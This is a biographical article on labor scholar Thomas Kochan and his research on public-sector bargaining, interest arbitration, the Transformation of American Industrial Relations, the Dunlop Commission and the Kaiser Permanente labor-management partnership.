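# Thomas Kochan: a career in the study of work, from labor bargaining to AI

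## Education and early research on bargaining, 1969 to 1980

Thomas A. Kochan (born 1947) is an American scholar of industrial relations, the study of how workers, unions, employers and government relate to one another and make rules about work. He joined the MIT Sloan School of Management in 1980 and co-directed its Institute for Work and Employment Research for decades. He is now professor emeritus and no longer co-director, though his MIT Sloan page still lists him on the institute's faculty as a "Post-Tenure" professor.

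Much of his research concerns collective bargaining, in which an employer and a union negotiate a contract that covers a whole group of workers. Under US law, wages, hours and working conditions are mandatory subjects of bargaining. If either side asks to negotiate about them, the other must do so in good faith, although neither has to agree to anything. Management makes most other decisions alone unless it volunteers to discuss them. These typically include what to produce, where to invest and often which machines to buy. A union can usually insist on negotiating the effects of such a decision, such as severance pay or retraining, but by then management has made the decision.

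Few private-sector workers now have a union to do any of this. Union membership in the private sector fell from 24.2 percent in 1973 to 20.1 percent in 1980, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Private-sector union membership rates, by race and gender, 1973–1980*. It was 5.9 percent in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026), though that average excludes October, when a government shutdown halted the survey. Membership is much higher in government, at 32.9 percent of all public employees and 37.8 percent of those in local government. Kochan began his research in local government, with firefighters, police officers and city halls.

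### Wisconsin and Cornell

Kochan (2017), in *Resume*, lists three degrees, all from the University of Wisconsin: a bachelor's in business administration (1969), and a master's (1971) and doctorate (1973) in industrial relations. Wisconsin's tradition in industrial relations went back to John R. Commons, an economist who arrived in 1904 and held that law, custom and organized bargaining shape labor markets along with supply and demand. Commons sent students out to interview workers and employers, and expected research to lead to legislation. His former students were largely responsible for Wisconsin's unemployment insurance law of 1932, the first in the country. Kochan's early projects closely follow this pattern, and state agencies were waiting for the results.

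Kochan taught at Cornell's School of Industrial and Labor Relations from 1973, first as an assistant professor and from 1977 as an associate professor. He spent his last Cornell year, 1979 to 1980, on leave at the US Department of Labor, in the office of the assistant secretary for policy, evaluation and research, and then moved to MIT. The *Resume* also shows a second line of work in these years, on private-sector unions. It included a 1977 study of joint union-management safety committees, a 1977 article on union attitudes toward cooperating with management, and a 1979 article on how American workers viewed unions.

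### Bargaining with a divided city hall

Kochan began writing about divided management in city bargaining as a graduate student, in the 1971 monograph *City Employee Bargaining with a Divided Management*, and developed the subject in a 1974 article, "A Theory of Multilateral Bargaining in City Governments". The standard two-sided model of bargaining fits a private company fairly well, because a chief executive can settle disagreements among the managers before anyone meets the union. In a city, the mayor, the council and the professional city manager each hold some legal authority over pay or budgets, and none of them can simply order the others to agree. In "multilateral" bargaining, more than two parties take part and the line between the union side and the employer side blurs.

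In a hypothetical case, a city manager's negotiator offers the firefighters a 3 percent raise and calls it final. The city council must approve the money, and several members owe their seats partly to the firefighters' campaigning, so the union goes to them. If they hint at 5 percent, the 3 percent offer was never final, and the union has no reason to make concessions to the negotiator. In the next negotiation, it may withhold concessions from the start. Division among city officials can also hurt the union, because it may reach a deal with the negotiator that the council then refuses to fund. In both versions, the outcome depends on conflicts inside the employer, which a model with two unified sides leaves out.

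Whether this is a defect is partly a political question. A personnel director will see the negotiator being bypassed, while a council member may see an elected official doing the job of deciding a budget. Kochan wrote a practical monograph for the International Personnel Management Association in 1973 on resolving management's internal conflicts before labor negotiations. In 1974, Division 14 of the American Psychological Association, its industrial psychology section, gave him the S. Rains Wallace Award for the best doctoral dissertation, an unusual prize for someone trained in industrial relations. Political scientists also noticed the work. *An interorganizational analysis of power conflict and settlements in public sector collective bargaining* lists the 1974 article in a footnote among the more promising recent attempts to explain conflict in public bargaining.

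### The Taylor Law experiment

By the end of 1974, 36 states had laws that let at least some public employees bargain, according to Anderson and Weitzman's *Significant Developments in Public Employment Disputes Settlement During 1974*. Few legislatures were willing to let those employees strike, so their unions needed another way to resolve deadlocks. New York tried two methods in succession with the same police and fire departments, which made the state unusually good for research.

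The first was factfinding. Kochan, Lipsky and colleagues (2009) recount the history in *The Long-Haul Effects of Interest Arbitration*. New York's Taylor Law of 1967 banned public-sector strikes and offered mediation, in which a neutral helps the parties reach their own agreement. If that failed, a factfinder heard both sides and recommended terms. Either side could reject them, and the dispute could then go to a legislative hearing. Public employees went on strike nearly forty times in the next two years. In 1974 the legislature switched police and firefighters to interest arbitration, in which a neutral outsider sets the terms of a new contract when the parties cannot agree. In New York the neutral chairs a three-member panel, with each side choosing one member, and the panel's award is binding. The legislature adopted the change as a three-year experiment.

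Most labor experts of the postwar generation opposed compulsory arbitration. They worried that arbitrators would split the difference between the two sides' last positions, so each side would do better by staying extreme than by giving ground. They also worried that a mayor or union leader who had once let an outsider make the decision and take the blame might prefer to do it again, which negotiators came to call the narcotic effect. In 1966, Carl Stevens had suggested requiring the arbitrator to choose one side's entire final offer, which would give both sides a reason to be moderate, but New York did not adopt this approach.

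Kochan studied the switch to arbitration with Mordehai Mironi, Ronald Ehrenberg, Jean Baderschneider and Todd Jick, in a book the *Resume* dates to 1978. They gathered data on all the police and firefighter bargaining units and interviewed union, city and neutral representatives. Kochan and colleagues later reported that under arbitration the probability of reaching an impasse, the formal deadlock that triggers the state's procedures, rose by 16 percent, and the probability of then settling in mediation rose by 13 to 18 percent. The parties were about 15 percent more likely to go all the way to arbitration than they had been to go past factfinding to a legislative hearing. They found no significant effect on wages. The team could draw no conclusion about strikes because none had occurred under arbitration or in the last round of factfinding.

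Kochan and Jick (1978), in *The Public Sector Mediation Process*, found that the new law had a marginal effect on the chance of settlement in small and medium cities and little or none in larger ones.

### Was arbitration addictive?

Kochan and Baderschneider addressed the narcotic effect in a 1978 article. Butler and Ehrenberg reanalyzed their data in *Estimating the Narcotic Effect of Public Sector Impasse Procedures* (1981), and Kochan and Baderschneider replied in the same issue. Ehrenberg had been on the original team, so both sides of the dispute knew the data well.

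Over the first five rounds of bargaining under the Taylor Law, the share of units reaching impasse rose from 41 percent to 47, 59, 61 and 65 percent. Buffalo reached impasse every time. The five largest cities in the sample did so in 90 percent of their negotiations, while 15 percent of police units and 8 percent of firefighter units never used the impasse procedures. Much of the increase came before arbitration was introduced in 1974, so arbitration cannot have started it. If units became dependent on the procedures, that dependence began under factfinding.

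But a rising trend does not prove a habit. Buffalo may keep returning because using the procedure once makes the next use easier, or because it has money troubles and hostile negotiators and would deadlock under any system. Butler and Ehrenberg tried to separate these two explanations. One of their tests used the order of outcomes in units that went to impasse in two of three rounds. If past use had no influence, the one settlement should fall in each of the three positions about equally often. It should tend to come first if the habit was growing and last if it was fading. They also ran a regression that controlled for whatever was constant about each city, such as a chronically bad relationship. They found a narcotic effect in the early years and the reverse in the later ones, when an earlier impasse made another less likely.

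Kochan and Baderschneider answered that the later reversal depended on which units were counted. In the later rounds, Butler and Ehrenberg had 23 units with the sequence impasse, impasse, settlement, when about 14 would be expected by chance. In the fuller sample, there were 11. Some of the missing units had been dropped because of rules about contract dates, and five because of an error in the code book that Kochan's own team had supplied. Kochan and Baderschneider also objected that both tests draw information only from units that changed their behavior, so Buffalo, the case policy makers cared about most, adds none.

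I would split the verdict. — no: the disagreement is partly about what the word means.

Negotiators ordinarily use "narcotic effect" to mean repeated or heavy reliance on a procedure, and Buffalo clearly fits that description. In the strict sense, the term covers only reliance caused by past use. The strict sense matters more to a legislature deciding whether to abolish arbitration, because abolishing it will not help a city that deadlocks for other reasons. A bargaining unit that never varies provides no evidence about which explanation is right, so leaving it out of a causal test is defensible, though doing so gives a poor description of the state. Kochan and Baderschneider conceded that the test of sequences was better than their own test, and their 1978 article had already reported that past use made a significant difference only in the second and third rounds.

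Both sides therefore agreed on an early effect. Chelius and Extejt (1985), in *The Narcotic Effect of Impasse-Resolution Procedures*, refined the test and applied it to New York and to new data from Iowa, Indiana and Pennsylvania. They found that the positive effect disappeared after the first years of bargaining under a new law. Even so, IZA World of Labor's *Alternative dispute resolution*, a later overview for policy makers, still warns that such procedures may be addictive.

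### The follow-up three decades later

Kochan studied New York again with David Lipsky, Mary Newhart and Alan Benson, comparing the experimental years with 1995 to 2007. They found much less reliance on arbitration in the later period.

| | 1974–1976 | 1995–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Firefighter negotiations reaching impasse | 57% | 28% |
| Police negotiations reaching impasse | 74% | 40% |
| Firefighter contracts set by an award | 26% | 7% |
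| Police contracts set by an award | 31% | 9% |

The later rates are estimates. No agency had counted how many units negotiated each year, so the team assumed that a third of roughly 423 units did. The years between have no usable figures, because the state did not collect them systematically and a flood destroyed what it had. Still, modest errors in the count could not explain such a large drop. Buffalo remained the exception and needed arbitration nearly every time.

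No police or firefighter unit staged a full strike in the thirty years, while New York teachers, whom the 1974 amendment did not cover, struck 33 times between 1977 and 2007. Kochan and colleagues caution that the strike ban and the Triborough Doctrine, which keeps an expired contract in force until a new one replaces it, may each have mattered as much as arbitration. But teachers worked under the same ban and doctrine, which somewhat strengthens the case that arbitration helped prevent strikes.

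Arbitration's effect on pay is harder to judge. Negotiated and arbitrated raises for police were nearly identical from 2001 to 2006, at 3.3 to 3.6 percent, but arbitrators base awards on comparable settlements, so the two should match whatever effect arbitration has on overall pay. The Empire Center's *Police and fire pay keep rising benefits sticky under arbitration*, which is critical of arbitration, argues that local officials who expect a generous award agree to terms they would otherwise have resisted. If so, a low rate of awards does not show that arbitration has little influence.

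A comparison between states avoids part of this problem. From 1990 to 2000, real police wages, adjusted for state income, rose 5.9 percent in arbitration states other than New York and 6.5 percent in New York. They rose 8.8 percent in states with only mediation or factfinding and 5.3 percent in states with no bargaining law. With controls for age, education and other traits, police in arbitration states earned about 19 percent more than those in states without a law, in both 1990 and 2000. The 2009 working paper describes a 1.6 percent contraction over the decade, but its regression table does not show one. Many of these laws were well over a decade old by 1990, so the comparison cannot show whether wages made a one-time jump when the laws were adopted. A 1999 study by Ashenfelter and Hyslop, which Kochan and colleagues cite, is better evidence on that question. It covered wage growth from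 1970 to 1990 and found an average effect of about zero, though some earlier studies had found small positive effects.

Arbitration had become very slow. In 1976 an award came an average of 300 days after the old contract expired; by 2001 to 2006 the average was 790 days for police and 751 for firefighters. Since a panel could not impose a contract longer than two years without consent, most awards covered a period that had already ended. Several interviewees blamed the Triborough Doctrine, which removes much of the pressure to finish, and some thought union members liked getting back pay in one lump sum.

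In the published version, *The Long-Haul Effects of Interest Arbitration*, Kochan, Lipsky and colleagues (2010) proposed a role for interest arbitration in national labor policy. Congress was then debating the Employee Free Choice Act, which never passed. The bill would have sent deadlocked first contracts at newly unionized private companies to arbitration. The 2009 version had acknowledged that results from police and fire departments might not carry over to private firms. It had also identified issues that arbitration handled badly. A New York court had in effect made retiree health care a nonmandatory subject, which put it beyond the arbitrators' authority. Health insurance and pensions needed larger changes than any single contract could bring, and disputes over new technology and staffing were becoming more common. On all of these issues, arbitrators preferred to leave new approaches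 to the parties.

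## The Transformation of American Industrial Relations and the debate over it

When Kochan arrived at MIT in 1980, the leading theory of American labor relations was still the one that John Dunlop, a Harvard economist and former secretary of labor, had set out in *Industrial Relations Systems* (1958). In Dunlop's theory, unions, managers and government agencies are actors in a system, and together they make the rules of work, such as pay scales and grievance procedures. Markets, technology and the distribution of power in society influence these actors. Shared beliefs hold the system together, because each actor accepts that the others have a legitimate role. When conditions change, the actors write new rules and the system continues.

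By the early 1980s, industrial relations theory no longer explained much of what was happening in American workplaces. Kochan (1992) recalled in *Teaching and Building Middle Range Industrial Relations Theory* that union membership had been falling for years before scholars in the field took the decline seriously, and that they still treated nonunion employment systems as exceptions. Kochan and several MIT colleagues, including Harry Katz and Robert McKersie, began their research with informal interviews inside companies. They found managers taking a harder line with unions while involving individual workers and small groups in solving problems on the job. Line managers had taken decisions away from labor relations specialists, and human resource staff who knew little about unions were gaining influence.

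Several years of case studies and surveys followed, many of them by doctoral students, and Kochan, Katz and McKersie drew the results together in *The Transformation of American Industrial Relations* (1986). The book won the Academy of Management's George Terry award, in 1987 according to Kochan's resume or 1988 according to Wikipedia.

### The old system and its rival

Kochan, McKersie and Katz summarized the book's findings in *U.S. Industrial Relations in Transition* (1984) while they were still drafting it. They traced the postwar system to the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, which made collective bargaining the center of national labor policy. Managers kept control of business decisions, while long, detailed contracts tied each worker's rights and duties to a specific job, and arbitrators settled disputes over their meaning. Employers could tolerate the cost as long as unions organized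 most of an industry, because few rivals could then undercut them by paying lower wages.

A rival nonunion model spread after 1960. IBM, Motorola, Eli Lilly, Sears and Delta Airlines had already shown that a large company could avoid unions through comprehensive personnel policies. Growing firms adopted similar policies in new plants, often in the South. They matched union pay where unions were strong, and elsewhere paid above the local norm but below the union rate. They also defined jobs loosely, told workers more about the business, and spent heavily on choosing and training supervisors. Kochan and his coauthors concluded that sometime in the 1960s nonunion employers overtook unionized ones as the source of new ideas about managing work.

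### Strategic choice at three levels

Their explanation rests on strategic choice, the idea that deliberate decisions by managers, unions and governments shape labor relations, along with market and legal pressures. But they cautioned that several people with different aims may make such a "choice", that nobody may have consciously planned it, and that circumstances always limit the options.

The decisions occur at three levels. At the top, executives set business strategy and decide where to invest. In the middle, the company negotiates with a union or writes its own personnel policies. At the bottom, in the workplace, workers deal with supervisors and each other every day. Dunlop's theory and American labor law both focused on the middle level.

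Suppose a pump manufacturer has one plant, a unionized one in Ohio, and needs a second. At the top level, its executives decide to build in rural Tennessee rather than expand in Ohio, and to resist a union at the new site. At the middle level, the personnel department sets pay at $14 an hour, more than the $11 local employers pay but less than the $18 in the Ohio contract. It also writes a complaint procedure to serve some of the purposes of a union grievance system. At the workplace level, the plant manager uses a handful of job titles instead of dozens and lets teams rearrange their own tasks. Workers who earn more than their neighbors and have some say over how they work have less reason to vote for a union.

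At the next negotiation in Ohio, managers can point to the cost of a pump made in Tennessee, and the union may give up pay or job rules to win the next product. A researcher who read only the Ohio contract would see the concessions but miss the decision that weakened the union, which was made years earlier at a level where the union was not represented.

Executives can also choose to work with unions. Philip Morris planned the work practices at its new Alabama plant with the Tobacco Workers union. In 1983 Xerox guaranteed jobs for three years, and in return the union gave up some benefits and let employee teams look for savings before the company contracted out uncompetitive work. Kochan and his colleagues called such deals strategic bargaining because the union trades contract terms for a commitment on investment or jobs.

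But such deals were rare. At most companies, managers were asking unions to cooperate in the workplace while executives moved investment to places without unions, which the three authors saw as a contradiction. If this continued, they expected union membership to shrink further and union leaders to come under pressure to stop cooperating. They also expected nonunion companies to innovate less in personnel policy, since the threat of a union had been one of their reasons for treating workers well.

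### Managerial choice or market pressure?

The case studies covered decentralized corporations that had grown quickly after 1960. Their nonunion plants were on average much newer than their unionized ones, as one would expect if the companies had been opening new plants without unions. To see whether this held more widely, the team used 1977 and 1983 surveys by the Conference Board, a business research group. Union membership fell significantly in firms that gave union avoidance a high priority, opened new plants or introduced new work practices in nonunion facilities. It also fell where no single union was dominant.

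Kochan, McKersie and Chalykoff (1986), in *The Effects Of Corporate Strategy And Workplace Innovations On Union Representation*, studied union avoidance at firms that were already partly unionized. The average firm had about 977 fewer union-represented workers in 1983 than in 1977. Firms that gave high priority to avoiding unions had 2,647 fewer. For a typical firm, this priority also reduced the chance that a union would organize a new facility from about 15 percent to less than 1 percent.

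The result for new facilities is stronger than the first result. The first is a headcount, so a large firm in a shrinking industry could lose thousands of union jobs whatever its executives thought of unions, and the industry's decline might also make them more eager to avoid unions. The result for new facilities is harder to explain by falling demand, because falling demand can close an old plant but does not determine whether workers at a new one organize. Even so, firms that faced weak unions may have made avoiding them a priority because it was easy.

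Market pressure on unionized employers was growing. Kochan and his coauthors cited estimates that union members earned 10 to 15 percent more than comparable nonunion workers in the 1950s and 1960s, and 25 to 30 percent more by the end of the 1970s. They also held that most American managers had never stopped opposing unions, and had put up with them in the 1940s and 1950s because fighting them cost too much. If managers' attitudes stayed the same and they acted on them once resistance became cheaper and more profitable, the change in costs explains much of the timing.

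Managers' choices are more useful for explaining why firms in similar positions behaved differently. Some kept investing in their unionized plants and resisted unions only at new sites. Others gradually moved products and jobs to nonunion plants, and a few tried to remove existing unions. Kochan and his coauthors attributed these differences to executives' outlook, their appetite for risk and the union's response, but conceded that these influences were hard to quantify. The evidence therefore supports the claim that company policy affected where and how fast unions shrank, but it does not show how much of the national decline would have happened without those policies.

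Audrey Freedman directed human resources research at the Conference Board, and the MIT team had used her survey reports, but she put far more weight on the market than they did. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Monthly Labor Review* (1988), she agreed that the changes were permanent but attributed them to foreign competition, deregulation and nonunion rivals. In a survey of 499 managers in 1983 and 1984, 193 named competitors as the most powerful influence on employee relations, 109 the recession and 82 changes in the structure of their industry. Across the same 197 bargaining units, managers mostly based their wage targets on the industry pattern in 1978 and on their own company's productivity or labor costs in 1983. Managers can report the pressures they feel more reliably than they can judge how far their own dislike of unions shaped their response.

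### Dunlop's objections

Dunlop, whose article ran just before Freedman's in the same issue, thought that both she and the MIT group were mistaking a bad decade for a new era. He cited the 1986 book as an academic version of *Business Week*'s 1981 claim that a new industrial relations system was taking shape almost unnoticed.

He argued that much of what looked new was temporary. Two-tier pay, which gives new hires a lower rate for the same job, had appeared in perhaps 10 percent of union contracts between 1980 and 1985, and employers were already phasing it out. He blamed wage concessions on an overvalued dollar, deregulation and a severe recession, and thought them small by historical standards. Average hourly earnings in manufacturing fell 22 percent from 1929 to 1933, but rose 22 percent from 1981 to 1986. Freedman replied that the supposedly temporary concessions were still in place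 after five years of recovery.

Dunlop also doubted that cooperation between unions and managers was new. Railroads and clothing manufacturers had set up joint committees in the 1920s and 1930s, and thousands more appeared during the Second World War. Dunlop had served on one at Kaiser Steel in the 1960s. Such committees usually began in a crisis and faded when the crisis passed or a committed leader left. Kochan and his coauthors had also noted in 1984 that similar experiments had eventually failed.

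He mainly argued that the basic features of the American system had survived. A single union still represented all the workers in a bargaining unit, contracts still ran for fixed terms, and bargaining was still decentralized. Employers opposed unions as fiercely as ever. He added that American workplaces were too varied for a new system to spread quietly, with 41 percent of employees in workplaces of fewer than 100 people. The MIT group could partly answer this last point, because it had claimed only that the companies setting the pattern used the new model, not that every nonunion employer did.

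For Dunlop, a fundamental change would have been one in the rules and institutions of bargaining, while in *Transformation* it was a change in how decisions at the three levels fitted together. *Arbitration and Collective Bargaining in the 1990s*, a 1986 paper based on the book, places the change in the relationships across levels that had given the New Deal system "its coherence and logic". Every feature on Dunlop's list could survive in a country where hardly anyone had a union, and to a large extent that is what happened. He was right about how bargaining works where it still exists. But he also wrote that the labor movement was "here to stay" and was already reversing some prominent losses. Private-sector membership kept falling, so the MIT forecast of further decline was much more accurate, although Freedman's explanation would have led to the same forecast.

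By 1992, Kochan thought people had become less interested in whether the changes were structural or cyclical and more concerned with how to cope with them. The usefulness of strategic choice was still sharply disputed, and he cited work by Lewin and by Chelius and Dworkin as part of that debate. He called the book an interim summary, left others to judge whether its framework amounted to a theory, and suggested testing the framework next through international comparison. Kochan, Katz, and McKersie published an update in the *ILR Review* in October 2016, as part of a symposium for the book's thirtieth anniversary. *Introduction to the Symposium on the 30th Anniversary* (Colvin 2016) opened the discussion, and *Revisiting the Kochan, Katz, and McKersie Framework* (Dyer 2016) applied the framework to the way companies organize work.

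### The Mutual Gains Enterprise

If executives had real choices, some of those choices might help workers without hurting the company. Kochan and the MIT economist Paul Osterman developed this idea in *The Mutual Gains Enterprise* (1994). They used "mutual gains" to describe employment practices meant to benefit both the firm and its workers, and grouped these practices into the same three levels. At the top, executives compete on quality and innovation more than on low wages, and give human resource concerns weight in business strategy. At the level of personnel policy, the firm provides training, avoids layoffs where possible and ties part of pay to results. In the workplace, employees work in teams with broadly defined jobs and help solve production problems.

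The earlier research had suggested why a company would need most of these together. In the unionized workplaces the MIT group studied, participation programs raised trust and motivation for a time, but on their own did little for costs or quality. Programs that also reorganized the work did more. Layoffs or a fight over union recognition could undo the gains in trust, so a plant manager's good intentions were not enough if decisions at headquarters worked against them.

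Kochan and Osterman did not expect the practices to spread unaided, even where they paid off. A firm that spends $5,000 teaching a machinist new skills may lose her to a competitor that spent nothing on training and can therefore offer higher pay. Both firms would benefit from a larger supply of skilled machinists, but each does better by letting the other pay for the training. Firms may also hesitate to offer job security, because the cost of keeping workers through a slump is immediate, while the benefit in trust and experience comes later and is hard to show to investors. Meanwhile, a competitor relying on low wages can undercut the firm before its investment pays off. Kochan and Osterman therefore wanted government and worker representatives to support the practices. Kochan soon had a chance to argue for this as a member of the Dunlop Commission, the federal panel on worker-management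 relations.

Other scholars objected to how this research measured success. Godard and Delaney (2000), in *Reflections on the “High Performance” Paradigm's Implications for Industrial Relations*, argued that leading American researchers had come to treat new management practices, rather than unions and collective bargaining, as the innovative force in the field. They said studies measured how many firms used the practices and whether performance improved, but paid too little attention to conflict and power. They wanted researchers to apply other standards as well, including industrial democracy, meaning workers' share in governing the workplace.

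A plant might introduce teams and raise output by 8 percent while wages stay the same, the pace of work goes up, and the workers have no way to refuse. The teams would count as a success in a study of company performance. A study of mutual gains ought to cover what the workers got, and Godard and Delaney would also ask who had the power to decide.

Kochan replied in the same journal with *On the Paradigm Guiding Industrial Relations Theory and Research* (2000), and Godard and Delaney published a rejoinder in 2002. Kochan had long accepted part of what they were asking for. In his 1992 paper, he had called the acceptance of conflicting interests the defining feature of industrial relations and criticized management scholars for treating conflict as something to be cured. He had also written that the field should care equally about fairness and efficiency, a standard by which higher output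 alone is not enough to show a mutual gain.

Godard (2004), in *A Critical Assessment of the High‐Performance Paradigm*, also questioned whether the practices worked as well as their supporters thought. He reviewed the research and concluded that they might perform no better than what people had long regarded as good management, and that their effects on workers and unions were uncertain at best. Like Kochan and Osterman, Godard called for changes in law and institutions. They wanted these changes partly to help firms overcome obstacles to adopting the practices, but he thought the problem lay in the employment relationship itself, which better incentives for employers would leave largely unchanged.

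## Public commissions, partnerships and the study of worker voice, 1993 to 2025

In March 1993 the Clinton administration set up the Commission on the Future of Worker-Management Relations, with John Dunlop as chairman. Kochan became a member, serving under the man who had disputed the argument of *Transformation* five years earlier. Other members included Richard Freeman, a Harvard economist, and Douglas Fraser, a former president of the United Auto Workers. Three members had been secretary of labor and one had been secretary of commerce, according to the Labor Department's announcement of the results, *Report and Recommendations of the Commission on the Future of Worker-Management Relations* (Rose, Gaskill and Desler, 1995).

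The administration asked the commission how to encourage cooperation between workers and managers, whether to change collective bargaining law, and how workplaces could settle more disputes without courts or regulators. The commission heard 411 witnesses at 21 public hearings. It published its findings in mid-1994 and its recommendations in January 1995.

### What the Dunlop Commission proposed

The Dunlop Commission (1994) thought American workplaces had become good at one kind of worker involvement and bad at another. In a national survey, 52 percent of employees said their workplace had a participation program, such as a team that worked on quality problems. Of the participants, 79 percent said the program gave them more say in their jobs.

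Forming a union was much harder. Workers waited an average of seven weeks for a vote after filing a petition, while both sides campaigned. Employers improperly dismissed workers in one of every four elections, and 41 percent of nonunion workers thought they might lose their jobs if they tried to organize. About a third of the workplaces that voted for a union never got a contract.

The commission therefore wanted elections held within about two weeks, and legal disputes over who could vote settled afterward. It also wanted courts to issue prompt injunctions when employers punished union supporters. For first contracts it proposed mediation and, in a few cases, binding arbitration, the procedure Kochan had studied in New York. The commission also proposed narrowing the legal definition of a supervisor, because supervisors have no right to bargain. Supreme Court rulings had broadened the definition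 so much that a nurse who directed an aide might lose that right.

Estreicher (1995), in *The Dunlop Report and the Future of Labor Law Reform*, supported the injunctions but opposed the two-week elections. Samuel Estreicher, a law professor at New York University, had served on an advisory group to the commission. He pointed out that the union decides when to file the petition, so a short campaign would leave many employers little time to respond. He thought the change would help unions win more often without making anyone more cooperative. The commission answered that both sides would still have enough time to make their case, and that parties often asked for hearings only to cause delay.

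Estreicher also cited an estimate that employers illegally fired about one in 60 union supporters. This is compatible with the figure of one election in four, because a campaign has many supporters. The estimate sounds far less alarming, but a single firing may be enough to frighten the other supporters.

### The ban on company unions

Employers mainly wanted a change to Section 8(a)(2) of the National Labor Relations Act, which forbids them to dominate or support a labor organization. Congress passed the section in 1935 to stop companies from keeping out independent unions by creating ones they controlled, but its wording covers much more than company-controlled unions. In December 1992 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, ruled against Electromation, a nonunion maker of electrical parts in Indiana. The company had formed "action committees" of employees to discuss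 absenteeism, attendance bonuses, pay progression and smoking.

The commission proposed to allow employee programs that discussed pay or working conditions, as long as this was "incidental" to a broader purpose. For example, if a quality team at a bottling plant traced faulty seals to the night shift, it could suggest a different schedule. The schedule is a working condition, but the team would be legal because it exists to improve quality. A standing committee that handled grievances and advised senior managers on pay would still be illegal. The commission cited one that Polaroid had disbanded in 1992.

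Estreicher considered this test unworkable because almost any serious discussion of safety or staffing involves working conditions. He wanted to limit the ban to truly deceptive practices. He also cited survey results from Freeman and Joel Rogers. Workers preferred an organization run jointly with management over one run by employees alone, by 86 percent to 9, and preferred that the company staff and fund it, by 52 percent to 34.

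Fraser dissented for the opposite reason. He feared that any exception would invite abuse, and held that employer-controlled representation was undemocratic whatever subjects it covered. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, agreed, complaining in *Dunlop Report Picks Right Targets, But Falls Short* (Johnson and McDonald, 1995) that the proposal "would allow the boss to decide who represents the workers". This was somewhat unfair, since the commission had said that participation programs were no substitute for a union and had kept the ban on company-dominated representation. But Fraser had a point about the survey, since workers who want to run something jointly with management are not asking for a committee that management can create and dissolve on its own.

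### Why no law followed

Dunlop had hoped employers would accept easier union organizing in exchange for more freedom to run participation programs. In November 1994, two months before the final report came out, Republicans won both houses of Congress. Employers could now hope to get that freedom without accepting easier organizing. Jeffrey McGuinness, who led a lobbying group for large employers, told reporters, "Whatever deals there might have been are now off."

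The trade may have been bound to fail anyway. McGuinness had already said in June, in *The Christian Science Monitor*'s "Dunlop Panel Ideas Face Political Reality Check", that neither side would give in. In *Labor Law for the 21st century*, Karl Klare, a law professor who had testified to the commission, called the election the crucial development. But he also thought that labor's supporters had got lost in technical details and never made reform matter to the nonunion majority, and that the final report lacked ambition.

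Congress then took up only the employers' half. The TEAM Act would have created a large exception to Section 8(a)(2). According to Government Executive's *Clinton Vetoes Team Bill* (1996), it passed the House by 221 to 202 and the Senate by 53 to 46, well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. In *Message to the House of Representatives Returning Without Approval Legislation* (1996), President Clinton rejected the bill because he said it would undermine crucial protections for employees. Neither side could now pass its preferred reform over the other's opposition.

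Even if Congress had passed all the proposals, the effects might have been modest. Mitchell and Zaidi observed in *The Dunlop Commission's omissions on American labor market policy* that the commission had documented widening inequality, lagging productivity and unemployment, then recommended changes mostly in bargaining law that seemed unlikely to do much about them. The commission had conceded that solving inequality was well beyond its mandate.

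Kochan continued to promote the idea of a bargain. Kochan (1995) subtitled *Using the Dunlop report to full advantage* "a strategy for achieving mutual gains". Kochan, Appelbaum and colleagues (2009) made a similar appeal in *Workplace Innovation and Labor Policy Leadership*. They urged the Obama administration to present the Employee Free Choice Act as part of the economic recovery program, because they expected the bill to fail if it looked like a favor to unions.

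By 2010 Kochan wanted more than small amendments to labor law. In *Rethinking and Reframing U.S. Policy on Worker Voice and Representation*, he called the labor relations system broken and quoted the commission's finding that the law did not protect workers' right to choose a union. He cited John-Paul Ferguson's research on organizing drives with enough support to petition for an election. Only one in five ended with a contract, and only one in ten did when the union's dispute with management led to an unfair labor practice charge. Kochan wanted to end the distinction between mandatory and other subjects of bargaining, and to stop denying representation to workers with some supervisory duties.

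He also objected to the legal line between a company's employees and those of its contractors. After a 1989 explosion at a Texas chemical plant killed contract workers, he had helped write a safety study for the federal government. The study found that companies left contractors out of their plants' safety programs partly because they feared becoming legally responsible as employers, so the legal line had made dangerous work more dangerous.

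### Kaiser Permanente

Kochan's best example of what bargaining could do outside these legal categories was Kaiser Permanente, a large nonprofit health plan with its own hospitals and clinics. Unions had helped to build it by enrolling their members after the Second World War, but by the mid-1990s it faced strong competition and a series of strikes. *Healing Together* (2009), by Kochan, Eaton and colleagues, begins with a meeting in December 1995. The leaders of 27 unions, representing 55,000 workers, came prepared for a fight.

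The head of the federal mediation service hosted the meeting, and the two sides agreed to try working together instead. In 1997 this led to a labor-management partnership, a standing arrangement in which unions and managers decide jointly on matters beyond the usual contract. *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026) describes it as the largest and longest-lasting in American history.

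One of the partnership's first big achievements was an agreement that protected workers from layoffs during restructuring or technological change. Without it, a records clerk who suggested a better way to computerize patient files might be helping to eliminate her own job. The agreement proved especially useful when Kaiser invested heavily in electronic medical records. Kaiser could keep this promise more easily than most employers because it was growing, and a growing employer can usually find other jobs for displaced workers. A shrinking employer may not have the budget to do so. Kaiser's workforce grew from about 55,000 to 90,000 between 1995 and 2005, according to *"Interest-based" negotiations*, a 2011 review of *Healing Together* in Monthly Labor Review.

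In 2005 the parties agreed to create unit-based teams. In each team, frontline workers and managers from one department, often with its doctors, meet regularly to improve how the department works. Kaiser now has more than 3,500 of them. The Labor Management Partnership's *Leading Change Together* describes jointly set targets, peer advisers who help the teams, and a database of the teams' projects.

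Since their first national negotiations in 2000, Kaiser and the unions have often used interest-based bargaining, in which each side starts by explaining what it needs and why. Suppose a clinic wants to stay open until eight. In ordinary bargaining, management might demand compulsory evening shifts, the union might refuse any change, and the two would then haggle over the number of evenings. In interest-based bargaining, management would explain that patients with day jobs are going elsewhere, and workers would explain that they have to collect their children at six. The two sides might then agree to pay volunteers extra for evening shifts or to hire people who prefer evenings.

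The method was already fairly common elsewhere. In a national survey of negotiators, Cutcher-Gershenfeld, Kochan and Wells found that about a third of those on the management side and nearly half on the union side had used it (*In Whose Interest?*, 2001). It works less well for money, since every extra dollar in wages adds a dollar to the employer's costs, however well the parties understand each other. In 2021 Kaiser and one group of its unions bargained mostly in the traditional way and settled just in time to avoid a strike.

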